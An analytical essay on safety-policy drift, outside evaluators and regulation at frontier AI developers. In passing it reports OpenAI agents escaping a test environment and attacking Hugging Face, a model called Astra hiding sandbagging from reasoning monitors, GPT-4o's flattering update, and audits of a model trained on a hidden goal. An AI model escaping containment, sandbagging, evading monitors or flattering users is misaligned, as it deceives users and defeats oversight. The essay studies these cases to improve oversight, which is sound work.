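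Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and later came to view it more favourably. Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise they had already doubted the company would keep. But they thought the decision made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would drop similar promises without copying the new risk reports.

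They also reported the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Removing that penalty might lead the company to estimate risk more honestly, although it would also accept more risk. After the change, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which fits this argument. But nobody can know whether it would have said so if the announcement had obliged it to stop.

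Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz thought it better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it quietly later, but concluded that the company now offered only statements of intent. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments would behave, and that the new policy still let outsiders verify more than before.

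The threshold for automated AI research is the clearest case of a developer rewriting a limit as its models approached it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. That month, five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey at first gave answers suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 might be close to it. Anthropic also removed the threshold that month and kept only a higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It revised the definition in April and again in July. According to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July change established that a steady pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

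Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". This is believable, since METR also struggled to measure the speed-up. Four months after the rewrite, the company declared the threshold met, so the change had not put it out of reach.

Some later revisions tightened the policy. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the policy did not list. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to demand outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

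Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, and since November, whether either applies has depended largely on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

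### OpenAI's rule about rivals, and its first Critical model

OpenAI made its own safeguards partly dependent on competitors ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed that category and introduced a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

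- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI admits publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors. But the first condition has a weakness that also affects Anthropic's argument about rivals. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they add about one percentage point. The Ministry of Defence made the same mistake of judging each contribution separately when it assessed hundreds of savings one by one.

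In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later, a different OpenAI model, Astra, did so well in tests of hacking ability that OpenAI said "we cannot rule out" that it had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI acted on that possibility without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

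OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run and isolated risky work from the internet. The company also extended its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures delayed research and cost a great deal, so they are better evidence of caution than a statement of values.

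OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after first determining that the model might be Critical.

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising the revision. Its posts explain the safeguards it chose for Astra but don't give a general standard fixed in advance, which the Deepwater Horizon crew also lacked for their pressure test. Without one, an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

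The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task, OpenAI's previous model tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected. This makes the other test results less reassuring, though a company trying to hide the problem would not have published it.

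OpenAI's framework sensibly treats experience with earlier models as useful evidence about existing risks, but states that new kinds of danger may need strong safeguards even if the harm has never happened. Months of uneventful use were reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, as METR argued, but they would not show that a more capable successor was safe.

### Closed teams and shorter tests

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or divided teams that worked on safety:

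| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI reassigned its six or seven members |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided responsibility among senior staff in existing teams, but denies disbanding it |

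Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, said when he left that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. The company later closed its Mission Alignment team, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and later left. The head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

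The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about words. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team while streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI replied that it still had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different people are now responsible for different risks.

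In the Nimrod case, the ministry's worst loss was a chief engineer who could make any project leader explain a hazard. This suggests that a board should ask whether Jain sees the whole analysis and can stop a release. OpenAI may have lost little if she does and can, but it has lost a good deal if she only collects reports from people whose teams have products to launch.

Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. A company with 100 safety staff and an ordinary turnover of 15% would lose 15 a year, and some would criticise it as they left. Safety staff have left Anthropic and xAI as well. More informative signs are whether safety staff leave faster than other employees, whether the company replaces them, and whether the replacements have the same authority.

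In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of newer models had only days. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its framework shortly afterward. The new framework called for automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, supported by occasional deeper studies. Automation can save time without reducing quality, but long laboratory studies are difficult to speed up, and the tests a computer can run quickly are the first to become too easy for AI models.

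In October 2024 Anthropic also extended the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, on the grounds that frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests. That is a good reason if the extra time led to better tests, which a board could check by comparing the tests used before and after the change.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

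OpenAI published its own account that May. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. It released the new version because of the favourable results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

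Product measures were particularly misleading here because people often enjoy flattery, so a measure of how much they like a model can rise as the flattery gets worse. Managers at BP could learn almost nothing about the risk of explosions from the injury rate, but neglecting a gauge did not improve that rate. OpenAI had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thought this might have contributed to the problem.

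The case is useful because OpenAI described its decision frankly, although flattery is not a catastrophic capability and testers must often have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI also corrected the mistake within days, whereas NASA took years to reconsider its burned seals. The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. By the time of Astra, it required models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether they behave as intended, before its own staff could use them.

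### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers showed some of the same signs in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in February to revise its draft safety framework within three months and missed the deadline. It released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one the following month. Meta's 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a dangerous model might not count as critical if a competitor had already released an equivalent one.

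There is much less evidence about the other three developers than about Anthropic and OpenAI, but that does not mean they are safer. Anthropic lists every revision of its policy with a date and a reason, and OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts. A developer that published nothing would show hardly any of the signs in the table. Boards and regulators should therefore treat missing records as a warning sign too, or they will penalise the companies that disclose most.

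### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues group the warning signs under four mechanisms, each with a counterpart in AI:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete with one another, and governments treat the contest with China as a matter of national security.
- **False assurance from past success** turns every uneventful release into an argument for the next.
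- **Structural secrecy** means that the ordinary division of work stops warnings from reaching the people who decide. Their industrial example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where operators had grown used to handling small faults informally and could not work out what was happening inside the reactor. At AI companies, safety staff and product staff may work with different information.
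- **Erosion of independent oversight** occurs when a regulator comes to rely on the industry it regulates. AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own tests.

Resignations and revised policies could equally mean that AI companies are drifting towards danger or that they are learning as the technology changes. These companies also know far more than NASA or Boeing did about how commercial priorities weaken risk judgment, and some employ people who write about it.

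They propose a way to distinguish the explanations. If companies are learning, their policy changes should follow new safety findings, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the rules should become more permissive. Three changes show how this might work:

| Change | Safety evidence behind it | Competitive pressure behind it | Better fit |
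|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival does without them, April 2025 | None given for this clause | More developers at the frontier, and its own o3 model due the next day | Drift |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Inconclusive biological tests | Fear of falling behind less careful developers | Both |
| OpenAI pauses training and tightens its controls, August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's test results | None given, and the delay helped its competitors | Learning |

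*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, gives the timing of the first change. That revision also made AI self-improvement a separate category of risk that OpenAI must test for, which looks more like learning. OpenAI adopted the third change in practice before writing it into policy. Someone else could reasonably choose different examples and reach the opposite conclusion about either company.

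Even a consistent pattern in three changes would mean little, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose rivals' major releases come at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given policy change is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

If policy changes had nothing to do with competitors, each would still have about a 63% chance of coming within 30 days after a rival's release, and all three would do so about a quarter of the time. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. The chance of all eight doing so would be about 1 in 40, so that pattern would be stronger evidence, though from only one company.

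Another weakness of relying on timing alone is that developers learn most about a model's dangers while testing it for release, so safety findings and commercial deadlines tend to coincide. To reduce this problem, one group of researchers could judge whether each change made a policy stricter, without knowing its date, while another group listed the safety findings and competitors' releases that came before it. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, so there may soon be enough revisions to try this.

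## Safeguards that can be used at AI developers

A warning sign does little good unless someone can make the company explain it and can delay a release if the explanation is poor. At the leading AI developers, nearly everyone with that power works for the company. Outside evaluators gained much better access in the second half of 2026, but if they find a serious danger, they still have to persuade the developer to act.

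### Who can stop a release from inside

A technical authority like the one the Columbia board recommended would need its own staff and computing power, and the right to refuse exceptions to safety requirements. No one responsible for launching a product should control its staff's pay. The leading developers' published rules meet only some of these requirements.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether to release the model and may accept risks the group would not. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse that decision, and OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 that the committee could halt a release. But the committee's members are part-time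 directors who learn about a model mainly from people who report to the chief executive. They could therefore approve a release without knowing about an important risk, just as the engineer who approved Boeing's stronger MCAS had the power to refuse it but did not know that it relied on one sensor.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer jointly made the final decision on a release and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Brinsa says the current officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. A founder is harder to ignore than the safety staff who were not invited to the Challenger teleconference, but he presumably also owns a large stake in the company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public.

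Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework leaves such decisions to internal councils and does not name a person who can refuse. A council may decide well, but the Nimrod inquiry found that when many people share responsibility for a risk, few of them feel personally responsible for it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies research on industrial disasters to AI (AUC is a common score for how accurately a model classifies things). It lists safety reviews without a veto among the hazards at AI companies. It argues that permission to object is not enough unless the organisation "has agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive", because otherwise the objector has to win the same argument before every launch. It also cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the group knew the dissent was an exercise.

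Even a risk department can give way to commercial priorities. Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

An AI developer could guard against this by writing down, before testing starts, which results will stop a release and who may make an exception. If the chief executive overruled the technical authority, the authority's head would send the objection straight to the board. The same rules would have to apply before employees start using a model, not just before its public release.

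### METR's six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under this arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do.

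Anthropic has compared these embedded evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a government that can penalise the bank. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

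METR has some financial independence because it is a nonprofit that relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. It depends on Anthropic mainly for this access, which the company could withdraw. So far, this has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic's reasoning, which it did in both of its 2026 reviews of the company's risk reports, though it agreed with the overall conclusions.

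Access to information is a harder problem. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed-up ran from 12 August, before the embedding, to 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. METR could disclose that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It still told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

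Under the embedding agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it also decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of them. A neutral person could make that decision instead, which would matter most when a fact is both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger.

### An evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a month before it announced METR's access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will try to make new models misbehave, assess whether the models act as intended, and test their safeguards.

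The money could pay for far more people than METR has. But Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, the same arrangement that led Gujarat's pollution auditors to report false readings. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its staff have good reason to want Claude to be reliable, but if they recommend holding back a new version, their colleagues will have to wait for it.

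Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement. It said a shared fund or a government should pay evaluators, and that it was paying Accenture itself because neither kind of funding existed yet. In October it added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

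The six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord could pay into a shared fund now, without waiting for a government, and let someone else assign the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment also paid for surprise rechecks of the auditors' work, but Anthropic's announcements don't provide for a second evaluator to repeat part of Accenture's work.

### OpenAI's evaluators and the argument over publication

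Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

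The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but engineers would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended redactions as protecting confidential information.

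OpenAI had used outside testers before. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, for abilities such as hacking and deception. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations to examine how it trains, monitors and uses models internally as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

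- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will choose its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.
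- Transluce is the fourth evaluator.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

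The rule about employees is a serious restriction. At Texas City and at the Nimrods' base, the clearest warnings came from conversations with the people who did the work. What an engineer tells Apollo may be the only evidence that a test was rushed. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, but readers will not know whether OpenAI refused to confirm something trivial or something alarming.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of that promise. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so the terms may improve.

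### How much an audit can assure

An evaluator who spends a week asking a model questions and one who spends a year inside the company can both announce that they found no serious problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four assurance levels so that readers could tell such claims apart:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
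| 1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum |
| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risk across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

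METR's access to Anthropic goes some way towards the second level. The fourth is still far off, so evaluators depend on the company being honest. Anthropic and OpenAI could fairly easily hide a model or a set of records from a team of six.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Companies could publish a redacted report, but their boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full version. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have both an interest in more auditing and unusual knowledge of it.

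They also want audit results to expire when the facts behind them change. If a developer releases a major model every three months and is audited once a year, the latest audit will be six months old on average, or two models out of date. An annual audit is more useful for things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing is the right model yet. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy good methods, and outsiders could judge whether an evaluator is competent or just friendly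 to the company.

The two approaches are useful for different questions. An auditor can already check whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were switched on. Predicting whether a model would resist human control in an untested situation is still a research problem, and an official-looking certificate could make it seem solved.

### Laws and pledges

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose their auditors before part of the audits' scope is settled.

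Three American states have passed laws regulating AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these laws impose. In Europe, the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps them show that they comply.

| Rule | Main duties | In effect | Power over a release |
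|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | None |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, reports of critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | No permission needed; fines for violations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | No permission needed; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
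| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year | January 2027; audits from 2028 | No permission needed |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assessment and reduction of serious risks, clear responsibility for them | Enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |

AI developers can release a model without outside approval, whereas an airliner needs approval from the FAA. The European Commission comes closest to having a similar role for AI. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would normally use these powers after a release, and restricting a model in Europe would not stop the company from using it elsewhere.

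A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with billions in revenue. In the earlier launch example, it would barely change the cost of going ahead. The American laws are more likely to work through publicity, because investors, journalists and prosecutors can cite a company's published safety framework if the company breaks it. This could also tempt companies to promise less in their frameworks.

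The European code is the only one of these rules that deals directly with the organisational failures in the disaster reports. Under the code, developers should say who owns each serious risk, who oversees it and who checks the work, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They should also maintain a healthy risk culture, in which employees can challenge decisions and their incentives do not encourage excessive risk. Anonymous staff surveys are listed as one sign of success. BP received the results of a staff survey two months before the Texas City explosion, and could have learned a lot by acting on them.

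A company could meet the culture requirement just by running a training course and putting up posters. Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that can be installed, and argue that it grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. A junior employee can halt work in practice only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. A regulator would therefore learn more by asking about the last three times an objection delayed a model, and what happened to the person who objected, than by reading a statement of values.

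### Dissent and incident reports

Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent needs protected channels, standing and a real chance of affecting the decision. California's SB 53 provides the protected channels. Large developers must offer an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, update the reporter each month and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law also forbids retaliation. But these protections cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a danger would have to rely on more general laws.

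Quarterly reports are too slow for a company that can release a model within weeks. A safety engineer with an urgent objection needs to be able to reach the board or its safety committee before the release, which Thiokol's engineers could not do before the Challenger launch.

Rules for reporting incidents can also miss safeguard failures that cause no known harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractors for 11 months, but this would probably not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

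Near misses like this are often the best evidence available before a disaster. NASA had seen burned seals for years before it lost Challenger. A better rule would also cover failed safeguards, unauthorised access and test results that contradict a risk report, even when no harm follows. Regulators could keep the details confidential and avoid punishing prompt reports, so that companies have less reason to classify an incident as minor.

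### Objections

**There are too few experts.** Giving each of the six companies in the White House Accord a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 36 evaluators who understand the most advanced models. If each team could cover two companies, 18 would be enough, but the companies have discussed forbidding this. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' methods were too inconsistent to compare. She added that an evaluator who tests a model without the software around it may miss much of what the model can do.

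The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to begin with the few most advanced developers. It is also a reason for companies to share evaluators, who would then see whether one company rates a risk "low" when another rates the same risk "moderate".

**Publishing evidence could help rivals.** This objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because a method that speeds up AI research could increase the danger if it spread. But it justifies withholding evidence from competitors and the public much more than from a regulator or a legislature. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a committee of British MPs METR's unredacted report on the company's research speed-up. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

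The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. Parliamentary committees do leak, so Anthropic's caution is not unreasonable. A few cleared specialists could read the report on the company's premises instead. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

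**Delay could hand the lead to less careful companies.** The strength of this argument depends on which work a review pauses. Suppose a careful developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and each review takes 20 days. If the review delays only the public release, the company loses revenue, but its researchers can keep working and preserve their lead. If the review also pauses training and internal use, three reviews use up the whole 60 days.

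Internal use can also be dangerous, so a company cannot always choose the cheaper kind of review. A rule that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage, which is one reason Amodei has called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The rule would still not cover developers in countries that did not adopt it. Evaluators who already work inside a company can also do much of their testing during a model's training instead of waiting until it ends.

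**Audits may become a paperwork exercise.** The Nimrod's auditors praised a well-kept database whose entries were wrong, and Kroll and colleagues group model-focused auditing with "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to choose their own tests instead of checking the ones a company selected.

Auditors can also be tested. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its inner workings and training data. A regulator could run similar trials before accrediting an auditor, and repeat them later without warning. It would then learn how often the auditor misses a planted fault,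 which it cannot learn by inspecting the auditor's paperwork.
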